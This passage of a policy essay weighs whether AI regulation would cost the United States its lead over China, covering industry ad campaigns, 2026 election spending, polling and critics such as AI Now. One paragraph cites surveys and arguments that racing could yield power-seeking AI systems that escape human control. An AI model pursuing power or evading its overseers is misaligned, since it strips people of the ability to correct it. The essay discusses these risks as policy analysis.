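His example from medicine has the same problem. Congress let the American drug regulator collect fees from companies and hire more reviewers, and the median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. Better-funded regulators are clearly faster, but even 9.9 months is longer than most estimates of the American lead in AI, so an AI regulator that worked at that speed would confirm the industry's fears.

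Environmental law offers a better test, because it imposed new duties on companies. Abiri cites a review of 58 studies which found that strict but flexible environmental rules generally raised productivity, and he credits California's requirement for zero-emission cars with helping to create Tesla. Those rules worked by creating demand for a cleaner product. A rule could do something similar for AI if customers wanted safer models and could recognise them. It is harder to see how a duty to test models for bioweapons risks would help a company build better ones.

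Some of his other evidence is only loosely connected to AI development. He describes a survey of institutional investors as early data on AI regulation, but the 57 percent who wanted clearer rules were talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. IBM reported that shared standards on the origin of data cut the time it needed to clear data by about 60 percent, but it made that saving through its own programme, which no government required.

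Abiri himself gives the best counterexample, the Dodd-Frank Act. Congress passed it after the 2008 financial crisis to restrain Wall Street, but it fell hardest on small banks, which had little to do with the crisis. The act raised costs in American banking by more than $50 billion a year. Ninety percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering mortgages or credit lines.

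Alexander thinks Colorado's AI Act of 2024 could have a similar effect. It applies to schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions about people. They must assess each year whether their systems discriminate, notify the people affected and let them appeal. He fears that small organisations will avoid AI altogether or buy only from one large supplier with good lawyers. He also thinks China expects to compete mainly by using AI widely, in factories, robots and drones, accepting somewhat worse models. If so, a law that discourages thousands of users could matter more to the rivalry than one that makes a few giant companies publish their safety policies. But Colorado's law also protects people from unfair decisions, and Alexander doesn't estimate that benefit or how many users the law would deter.

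The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Abiri's: how much regulation slows companies depends heavily on its design. That is enough for supporters of SB 53, who can concede that the law slows companies slightly and still point out that it reduces the U.S. lead by only a small part.

### Would China slow down too?

American rules might also slow China, even if Chinese companies never had to follow them. In September 2026, after President Trump rejected calls for tighter regulation, ChinaTechNews.com's *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarised an argument that compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier behind it, who slows down when the boat does.

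Distillation means training one model on the output of a better one. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that Chinese developers depend on it because they have only about a tenth of the computing power available in the United States. If American companies released better models more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to learn from.

Suppose Chinese developers can copy every American advance after three months but cannot go beyond it. A permanent 2 percent slowdown in the United States would slow China by 2 percent as well, and the gap would stay at three months. If American developers stopped for two months, Chinese developers would come within a month of them. But after American work resumed, Chinese developers would have nothing new to copy for two months, and the gap would return to three months.

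A six-month pause would be riskier. Chinese developers would catch up after three months, and what happened next would depend on whether they could advance by themselves. Their shortage of computing power suggests that they would advance more slowly than American companies do now, and Abiri cites two researchers who think it is harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it. But Chinese developers may still be able to advance without American companies to follow. Abiri also reports that 47 percent of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China, and he describes DeepSeek's efficient methods as real innovations made under a shortage of chips.

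The comparison is probably reliable enough for mild rules, which impose little burden anyway. It is least reliable for a long pause, the measure against which opponents of regulation have their strongest case.

If American progress helps China advance, then repealing rules to go faster will speed China up too, and the American lead will not grow much. But supporters of safety rules also want companies to protect their models from theft and copying. The better that protection works, the less China depends on American progress, and the less an American slowdown would slow China.

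## Do voters accept the argument?

When pollsters make them choose, most American voters prefer stricter AI rules to a better chance of staying ahead of China. Technology companies and their executives have nevertheless funded advertising for the opposite view for years. The American Edge Project first fought antitrust bills and later turned to AI. A newer organisation, Leading the Future, also spends money on elections.

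### The American Edge Project

The American Edge Project dates from late 2019, a few months after Chris Hughes called for Facebook's breakup. Its first tax filing showed a single donation of $4 million. Because Facebook had said it was contributing, the watchdog Tech Transparency Project inferred in its 2022 report *Working the Refs* that the company was the only funder at that point. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* puts Meta's contributions over the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years at $38 million. The group received another $47.5 million the following year from a source it did not have to name.

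Its first advertisement, in August 2020, praised technology for keeping the country connected during the pandemic and mentioned no policy. After the House Judiciary Committee approved the antitrust bills in June 2021, the group published a list of five ways it said the bills would let China win. That August it launched a television advertisement called "Who Will Lead?", which warned that "overreaching bills will strengthen our adversaries". The advertisement ended with the Chinese, North Korean, Iranian and Russian flags as the narrator asked whether America or someone else would lead the future. Tech Transparency Project objected that there was no evidence that regulating Facebook would help North Korea in the marketplace. This objection is fair for North Korea but weaker for China, which has large internet companies.

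Another business group, the Connected Commerce Council, ran Facebook advertisements that read, "Should Washington adopt Chinese-style economic policies?" People who clicked "No" reached a petition against the House bills. The American Edge Project had warned that the bills would make the United States lose to China, whereas the Council implied that they would make it resemble China. The two warnings are hard to reconcile, because if Chinese-style policies ruin businesses, China should be easier to beat.

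Much of the group's advertising seems to have been meant for legislators rather than voters. Between February and October 2021, it spent about $935,000 sponsoring newsletters from Axios, Politico and Punchbowl, which congressional staff read. Politico's marketing department said one of these newsletters reached 82 percent of Senate offices. Frances Townsend, who signed two of the former security officials' letters against the bills, helped lead the group's national security board. At least half of its 24 member organisations received money from the group or Facebook.

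The American Edge Project took up AI regulation in 2024. Transformer found that between February and June the group spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook advertisements, which 6 million to 7.5 million people saw. One called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The advertisements did not name the bills they opposed, so readers could not judge how much any bill would slow American companies. In 2025 the group ran more advertisements on Facebook and television, urging the country to "protect America's competitive edge".

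### Leading the Future and Public First

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC focused on AI, launched in August 2025. According to Transformer, it set out to support candidates who shared "the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The group wants light regulation and a single national standard.

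Leading the Future gets its money from a small group of donors. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, counted $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. Leading the Future passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A third affiliate, the non-profit Build American AI, runs advertisements about legislation instead of candidates, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

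Build American AI has made the China argument to the public most directly. WIRED reported that marketing agencies were offering social media influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. An employee of one agency said the client wanted influencers to explain "why beating China is so important". Tech Oversight Project (2026), which reproduced the report, includes part of a sample script in which the influencer worries that China could get "personal data from me and my kids" and take American jobs, then declares, "I'm Team USA!!!" These lines present the rivalry as a personal concern for viewers without explaining why a safety rule would affect it.

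Public First, a rival network that supports stronger safeguards, appeared a few months after Leading the Future. Its central organisation, the non-profit Public First Action, has received $40 million from Anthropic and funds three super PACs, including Jobs and Democracy for Democratic candidates and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network another $1 million.

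Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the non-profit Public First Action from using the company's money on elections. But the group has given its super PACs about $24 million and does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot easily tell whose money that was.

Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead of China, so the leading donors on both sides accept the rivalry but disagree about which rules the country can adopt and still win. Both networks also depend on people with a financial interest in AI regulation. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors had given such groups more than $180 million before the 2026 elections. The centre, which campaigns for limits on political money, argues that spending on this scale drowns out ordinary voters.

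### The primaries and Alex Bores

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to Sledge's analysis of federal records. They spent $21.3 million of that on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City.

*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) gives slightly higher figures for the race, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. Outside groups spent over $40 million in total, making it the most expensive House primary of the year. Bores lost the primary in June.

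Bores's defeat does not show that voters rejected AI safety laws. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so voters who wanted such laws could choose either man. The result also does not show that the industry's money was decisive, because the network supporting Bores spent nearly twice as much as the one attacking him.

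Other politicians may still have learned from the race that writing an AI law can attract $8 million of hostile advertising. That could influence them even if no voter accepted, or even heard, the China argument.

Leading the Future had a strong record elsewhere. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed won their primaries, one lost, and two had not yet faced voters. But a super PAC can achieve a high success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. The clearest example in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network and a model for the AI groups, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

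### What the campaign advertisements were about

The advertisements voters saw in these races often did not mention AI, according to Koltai's analysis of more than 300 online video campaigns. With money from Leading the Future, Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while American Mission promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also varied how they portrayed Trump to suit the audience. The Texas Tribune (2026) likewise found that AI-linked groups with generic names ran advertisements in Texas that did not mention AI.

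Leading the Future's affiliates had plenty of money and an official aim that named China, but their advertisements often appealed to party loyalty and left out AI. Those advertisements could not have persuaded anyone that regulating AI would help China. Perhaps the affiliates' strategists doubted that the China argument would win votes. But Public First also left its own cause out of advertisements, so strategists on both sides may have thought that few people choose a member of Congress because of AI.

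### The November results

The networks became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. AI super PACs of every kind spent $79 million over the election cycle, across 68 House and Senate seats.

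Sataua compiled results for the most competitive races, including these:

| Race | Candidate | Backed by | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | American Mission and a group that promotes data centres | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Public First network | $274,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Leading the Future network | $260,000 | Won |
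| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (Republican) | Public First network | $857,000 | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (Republican) | Leading the Future network | $590,000 | Lost |

Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but party explains the results in the table better than AI policy does. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and Stan noted that most Republicans either network backed in the closest races had lost. In Florida, the Democrat backed by the industry beat the Republican backed by the safety network.

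Anger about data centres affected some races. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline", and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited the issue with helping Democrats. On the day of the midterms, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that people oppose data centres mostly because of their effects on the environment and on life nearby. People's views on a local data centre therefore don't necessarily show whether they favour strict safety testing or believe it would help China.

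To judge from election results whether voters accept the China argument, a researcher would need many similar races, with voters hearing the argument in only some of them. The 2026 races did not come close to meeting these conditions. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

### What the polls ask

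Pollsters can ask voters about the argument directly, but the result depends heavily on the question. The American Edge Project commissioned five polls from Ipsos between October 2020 and September 2021. The project's board members publicised the finding that 81 percent of voters thought it dangerous for the United States to fall behind other countries in technology. In a 2021 poll by Vox and Data for Progress, 59 percent supported breaking up the big technology companies.

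Both results can be accurate. The Ipsos question is close to premise 1, that the two countries compete in a technology that matters for security. People can agree with that premise and still believe that a breakup would do no harm. The group nevertheless headlined its September 2021 poll with the claim that voters wanted Congress to focus on security and jobs, "Not Breaking Up Tech Companies".

More recent surveys that ask only about leadership have the same limitation. They show that premise 1 is popular, but not what people would give up for the lead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* asked people to rate the importance of U.S. leadership in AI from 0 to 10. Men gave higher ratings than women, and older people gave higher ratings than younger people. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 22 percent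 thought it not too important, or not at all important, for the United States to lead the world in developing AI.

*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported that more people supported AI safeguards and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. A coalition of artists' organisations, which want copyright protection, commissioned the poll. People who support both safeguards and leadership count towards both totals, so the comparison does not show which they would choose.

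The most useful poll questions make voters choose between caution and speed. In a 2024 poll that Transformer quoted, voters of both parties thought "taking a careful controlled approach" to AI was more important than moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME also reported polling in which a large majority of voters were sceptical of racing China without domestic regulation. But the wording of the 2024 question favours caution, since few people want to argue against being careful, and it does not present losing the lead as a consequence of caution.

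Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports on an April 2026 poll in which voters had to choose between stricter AI rules and competitiveness. A majority chose the rules, even if that meant potentially giving up the lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats and independents were. In the firm's February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, more people expected AI to change their lives for the worse than for the better.

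Respondents to the April question had to suppose that the country might lose its lead because of stricter rules (premise 3), then say whether the rules would be worth it (premise 5). Most said yes, which is the clearest evidence that voters reject the argument's conclusion. But "stricter rules" can mean anything from publishing a safety policy to a long pause, and "potentially" lets respondents assume the loss will never happen. They also give up nothing by choosing safety in a survey, and may not care enough about the subject to vote on it.

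Support for regulation extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation, and agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States. This is little guide to what the Chinese government will do, but it is at odds with the idea that the Chinese public is eager to race ahead without rules.

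### Does hearing the argument change minds?

Even a perfectly worded poll measures opinion at one moment, so it cannot show whether the China argument has reduced support for regulation. To test that, researchers need an experiment in which they randomly assign who hears the argument.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes an experiment of this kind. All participants read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random, one of which made a nationalist argument. The prompt concerned surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda, so the experiment tested opinions about a military contest. After reading the nationalist article, a person might support military AI more without being less willing to require OpenAI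 to test a chatbot.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* also includes an experiment in which people judged proposed regulations with different features. The experiment can show which kinds of rules people prefer, but not how they react to a warning about China.

No study appears to have measured how the China argument affects support for a particular AI rule. An experiment could describe the same rule to all participants, such as a 30-day safety test before release, and warn a randomly chosen half that the rule would help China. The difference in support between the halves would be the effect of the warning. Another group could read the warning with a reply, such as that China regulates its own developers, because the argument may be much less persuasive once someone answers it.

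## What do the AI Now Institute and other critics say?

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, has been answering the China argument since 2019. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the institute and former Google employee, called the industry's warnings about China "a really convenient narrative". In remarks that appear in the institute's *The Phony Patriots of Silicon Valley*, she said that the narrative evoked nationalism and a red scare and implied that regulation or a pause to consider ethics would get in the way of "winning".

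*AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) is mostly about people resisting AI, such as tenants who opposed facial recognition in their housing and students who protested against technology companies' contracts with military and border agencies. It also notes that people increasingly talked about an "AI arms race" with China. The AI Now Institute later summarised this part of the report as saying that the loudest voices came from the technology industry and the defence establishment. Talk of a race made both parties want faster development, and its promoters used it to push back against calls for slower, more careful work.

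The AI Now Institute also compiled a timeline of statements about the race from November 2017 to September 2023. It misdates at least two of them, listing the National Security Commission on AI's final report under May 2021, two months late, and Mark Zuckerberg's remark about facial recognition under August 2018, four months late. These mistakes don't change the general picture. A bigger limitation is that a list of statements about a race can't show how often politicians discussed AI without mentioning one.

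In April 2023 the institute developed these observations into a paper on AI policy as industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries. It makes four main claims:

- The race narrative has grown from an occasional talking point into the business of permanent institutions.
- Its promoters treat AI companies as strategic national assets.
- The narrative shields those companies from antitrust and privacy law.
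- Public investment that officials present as a way to spread AI more widely ends up strengthening the largest cloud companies.

### Institutions and strategic assets

AI Now's best evidence that the narrative became an institution is the Special Competitive Studies Project, through which Eric Schmidt continued the national security commission's work after it closed. The project shows that someone in Washington will keep raising the rivalry with China, but not that they will always do so on the companies' behalf. The commission itself warned that a concentrated industry was a danger to the country.

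Schmidt's new organisation described technology platforms as "tools of statecraft too powerful to ignore". The AI Now Institute argues that people who see companies this way resist regulating them and want the state to support them. That often happens, but governments can also control a company more tightly because it is strategically important. The US government restricts sales of Nvidia's chips to China, against the company's wishes, because the chips are so important to AI.

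Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, also claims that the firms present themselves as too strategically important to fail. The phrase adapts "too big to fail", which describes banks whose collapse would do so much damage that governments feel obliged to rescue them. Even an AI company that is not near collapse can cite its importance to the country when it asks for faster building permits, defence contracts or protection from lawsuits. OpenAI's March 2025 request for liability protections, which it linked to competition with China, fits Khlaaf's description. The companies' descriptions of themselves do not show whether the government would rescue one that was failing.

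### Privacy law

Much of AI Now's evidence on antitrust comes from the industry's campaign against the 2021 House bills. Its main recent example on privacy is the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a proposed federal law. In September 2022, a vice president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill could make American companies less competitive when the country was "in a global race with China to lead the world in AI".

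People who make this argument often assume that Chinese companies can use personal data as they like, or that Chinese people do not mind. Venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee has said Chinese users tend to be more willing to trade some privacy for security or convenience. The AI Now Institute replies that China has a growing body of data protection law, and that Chinese consumers and workers have objected to technologies such as facial recognition in residential areas.

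This reply answers the claim that Chinese companies face no rules, but it leaves open how much the rules burden them. AI Now acknowledges that the experts it cites do not call the Chinese laws sufficient or guarantee that officials enforce them. The paper also does not show that the argument about China defeated any privacy bill. AI Now found "promising signals" that the government had not wholly accepted the industry's reasoning, chiefly President Biden's order on competition. "Shields" is therefore too strong a word, because AI Now documented only that the industry tried to use the narrative as a shield.

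### The National AI Research Resource

AI Now begins its claim about public investment with the national security commission, which warned that AI start-ups had "narrowing paths to growth" and proposed a shared computing service for researchers. The National Science Foundation and the White House science office then designed one, the National AI Research Resource, to offer data and computing power to researchers around the country. Its planners said it would "democratize" AI.

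AI Now objected in a formal submission to the task force planning the service. Under the plan, the government would rely on partnerships with private companies instead of building its own computing infrastructure. Only a few companies own infrastructure on the necessary scale, so AI Now concluded that, for some years at least, the government would have to license it from the same companies whose dominance the service was supposed to reduce. Committing its budget to renting would also give the government less reason to create a public alternative.

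The director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which credits itself with the original idea, defended renting from commercial cloud providers. The director said they were "already doing the innovation" and spent huge sums to keep their equipment up to date, so the government did not need to build its own data centre. This is a serious point, since a public data centre would be expensive and could soon be obsolete. It would probably also run on Nvidia's chips, so building one would replace dependence on the cloud companies with dependence on their supplier.

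AI Now's forecast that researchers would depend on the cloud companies follows almost directly from the design of the planned service. The claim that the service would strengthen those companies is weaker if it refers to their revenue. The commission had suggested starting with $30 million a year, while the five largest American technology companies together spend about 5,000 times as much on research. Even a service many times larger would add little to their revenue. The more likely harm is that the government fails to build an alternative.

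AI Now also predicted that support for AI as a national asset would "eventually protect these companies from structural regulation", such as breakups. This is the least certain part of its argument, because two years later, under a president who often talked about beating China, the Justice Department was still asking a judge to make Google sell Chrome.

### The later reports

The AI Now Institute does not object to industrial policy in principle. Its 2024 work on the subject described the Biden administration's approach as a notable departure from decades of free-market thinking, and blamed that thinking for harming the public, with especially stark effects along racial lines. The institute's *AI Nationalisms* (2024) cites work on how to run industrial policy democratically and what conditions to attach to public money. A supporter of the research service could use the same idea and require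 cloud companies to accept conditions in return for public contracts.

By 2025 AI Now was concentrating on why people accept the companies' plans. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) discusses an "AI Arms Race 2.0" alongside the idea that companies are too big to fail and what it calls the mythology of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The chapter on these ideas, *AI's False Gods* (AI Now Institute, 2025), argues that they make AI's present course look inevitable and essential to American prosperity and global dominance. AI Now admits that this makes the course unusually hard to contest.

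Leach's study of the Senate hearings supports part of this account. It found that senators shared the industry's assumptions that AI was inevitable and served the nation. But neither Leach nor AI Now shows that legislators would have passed stricter laws without those assumptions.

### Who promoted the race?

*When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished paper of April 2026 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, gives the most detailed account of who promoted the race narrative. Liu summarised it for Transformer, the publication that Hashim edits. The researchers traced how technology companies used the narrative in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, and compared their requests with the policies and contracts that followed. Liu does not explain how the researchers chose their examples, so the summary is better evidence that companies used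 the narrative than of how typical they were.

The critics' history begins in 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the moment to the space race. The following year, Facebook cited the rivalry to argue against regulation, and defence companies then cited it to argue for more military AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir, a data company whose chief executive said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would, won military contracts worth up to $10 billion.

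The later history shows how easily the narrative can support opposite policies. Biden officials cited the race as a reason to deny China advanced chips, while Trump officials cited it as a reason to sell American technology as widely as possible. Liu attributes the change partly to each president's advisers. Several of Biden's believed that AGI might be near and that the first country to develop it could gain a lasting advantage. Some of them came from organisations concerned with catastrophic risk, and other critics hold this against AI safety advocates. Trump's advisers came largely from the technology industry. David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI.

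These connections are documented, but their influence is mostly inferred. A former investor may favour light regulation because of his investments, or may have invested because he already believed in the technology. Liu also mentions that Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Their combined $6 million was about 2.5 percent of the record $239 million the fund raised, and is weak evidence of who shaped AI policy.

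Ó hÉigeartaigh had called the narrative a fiction in earlier work, which both *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* and Rendall and colleagues quote. He was criticizing a strong version, in which China is racing to build superintelligence and use it to dominate the world. He concluded that this version was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

### Racing as the danger

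AI Now objects to what companies gain from the race narrative, but Rendall and colleagues worry more that governments will act on it. Their October 2026 paper describes three risks of an actual race to superintelligence.

The simplest risk of a race with China is that the United States might lose. The second is war. A race would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. It would also make the balance of power harder to judge, because AI cannot be counted as easily as planes or missiles, so both sides might expect to win. If one country seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, the other might consider attacking first. Rendall and colleagues think there are reasons to doubt that it would attack. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it.

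The third risk is that people lose control of the technology. A race favours developers who disregard safety, because they can build powerful AI faster and more easily. It also leaves less time for research on making AI pursue the goals its designers intend, and it encourages secrecy. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. Other experts disagree about how likely this is to end in disaster. Their paper quotes a review of the evidence which found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large threat to human survival or that they pose none.

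Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cited the same danger as a reason to race. He wrote in June 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it and spend the time on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan works only if China does not attack while it falls behind, and then either accepts American terms or is defeated with acceptable losses. The US government would also have to care enough about safety to use the time, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

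The last condition seems the most important. A lead makes people safer only if someone is willing to give up part of it. Someone who opposes every safety rule because it might shorten the lead by a month is refusing to trade any of the lead for safety, and Aschenbrenner's case for racing depends on that trade.

### Where the critics disagree

AI Now and Rendall and colleagues could end up disagreeing about remedies. AI Now wants to reduce the power of the largest companies and thinks competition is good for the country. Rendall and colleagues warn that market competition, like an arms race between states, could encourage developers to loosen their safeguards, and that the least cautious developer might decide the outcome for everyone. On their reasoning, breaking a leading AI developer into several rivals could increase the danger unless safety rules bound all of them. They also discuss proposals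 to concentrate advanced research in a single international monopoly, which would probably alarm anyone mainly concerned about concentrated power.

Critics also disagree about who is responsible for the narrative. In *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks reviewed the academic and policy literature and gave a larger role to government officials and policy commentators, who regard AI's military uses as vital to national security. If He and Heeks are right, the narrative would survive even if the companies stopped lobbying. The two accounts are compatible, since companies can exploit a fear they did not create.

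Other critics object to the word "race", but corporate power is not their main concern. Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, says the word obscures the differences between the two countries' goals. Private investment drives American AI, whereas state planning drives China's. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that a group of British experts, whose essays the University of Cambridge published in 2026, worried that the framing could become self-fulfilling whether or not it was accurate.

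Campaigners against data centres object to local harms, so they do not need an opinion on Chinese AI. OpenAI and other companies cite China as a reason to build quickly, but a resident could agree that the United States must stay ahead and still want the data centre somewhere else. One town's refusal probably does the country little harm if the developer can build in another, but refusals on the scale of the November 2026 ballot measures could slow construction. Even if Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project is right that Chinese propaganda encourages the opposition, a complaint about pollution can still be accurate.

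### Objections and replies

Much of this criticism is open to the objection that an argument can be true even if companies profit from it. AI Now can answer with its argument that domestic competition makes the country stronger. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry with earlier interest groups that had privileged access to information and exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison is a good reason to ask companies for evidence, but it cannot show that they are exaggerating now.

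Liu accepts that some promoters of the race are also sincere, as do Rendall and colleagues. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI is a puzzling case. In 2025, he ran an advertisement urging Trump to win the "AI War". The same year, he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks. *Superintelligence Strategy* warned that several powers gambling on AI they might not control would amount to "global Russian roulette". Wang may have distinguished between military uses of AI and a race to superintelligence, or he may have chosen his message to suit his audience. Quoting either statement alone would give a false impression of his views.

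The critics' case is weakest on China's intentions. Abiri, himself a critic of the race narrative, reports that Xi Jinping told officials in October 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". That is plainly a competitive aim, and it undermines any suggestion that Americans invented the rivalry. The critics' best reply is that wanting to lead in AI is different from racing to superintelligence. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which suggests that it sees AI as a general-purpose technology, not a weapon that gives lasting dominance to whoever gets it first. Liu adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would need.

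Liu also notes that Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), a leading Chinese developer, had raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This comparison is better evidence of resources than of ability, since Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was only six or seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

Public plans and budgets also cannot rule out a secret programme or a change of policy. Rendall and colleagues write that China is not obviously acting, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. The available evidence supports their cautious wording better than the word "fiction".

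The claim that American talk of a race could make China race is plausible but has little direct support. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. One Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line, which announced a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails, but this is one person's impression. Hass says that Chinese policymakers now have an incentive to make all their own chips, but that could be a response to American export controls rather than to talk of a race.

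The critics have aims and funders of their own. AI Now is an advocate as well as a research group, and in late 2026 it sent Congress a statement on a bill and testified to New York's city council. It also opposes the largest technology companies more broadly, so its hostility to the China argument is no more surprising than their enthusiasm for it. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), funds work on catastrophic risks from AI, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. It also supports the centre where Liu works as a journalist. But the article discloses these links, and it lists CSET and RAND, which Open Philanthropy funded, among the organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's belief in a race.

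## Did AI safety advocates feed the argument or oppose it?

Several prominent AI safety advocates have said for years that the United States must stay ahead of China, and some of them have also asked for the kind of rules that technology companies resist by pointing to China. Whether they fed the companies' argument depends on which of three claims they made: that the two countries are racing, that the winner will gain lasting dominance, or that safety rules would make the United States lose. Only the third is an argument against regulation. The first two support it indirectly, because a short delay looks more dangerous if the countries are close and the loser can never catch up.

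Safety advocates often described a race, and some predicted lasting dominance, but few said that rules would make the United States lose its lead. The main exception is Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who in 2025 called that argument "absolutely correct" but did not conclude that the country should have no rules.

### Aschenbrenner and the decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the claim about dominance most forcefully. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length argument that human-level AI could arrive by 2027, Lawfare reported. In its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that "the United States must win".

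Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in AI could be just as decisive. He thinks a few months might be enough if AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly.

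The Gulf War shows that a large lead in weapons can win a war, but not that a few months' lead in AI would produce decades of progress in weapons, which somebody still has to build and test. Aschenbrenner concedes that many frictions could slow the process.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls this view the dominance doctrine. It assumes that the leading country's AI will speed up AI research enough to keep widening that country's lead, and that people will be able to control the resulting systems. If they cannot, arriving first gives no one an advantage.

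Under the dominance doctrine, every month counts, as Mark Zuckerberg later said when he opposed rules that slow releases. But Aschenbrenner also wanted to use some of the lead for safety, perhaps by delaying for six months at the most dangerous stage or devoting a large share of computing power to safety research. A two-year lead would give developers time for this, but a two-month lead would leave no margin.

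He also wanted AI companies to protect their research much better, because he thought China could otherwise steal their methods or finished models. This would considerably burden American developers, and SB 1047 would have required a version of it. He came closest to the argument against regulation when he wrote that China might move faster by avoiding "unreasonable regulation and delay". He did not name any such regulation, and in the same sentence he warned that China might also skip the good kind of caution.

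Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in the race too. Transformer reports that he launched a hedge fund soon after publishing and that it now manages more than $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

### Amodei's buffer

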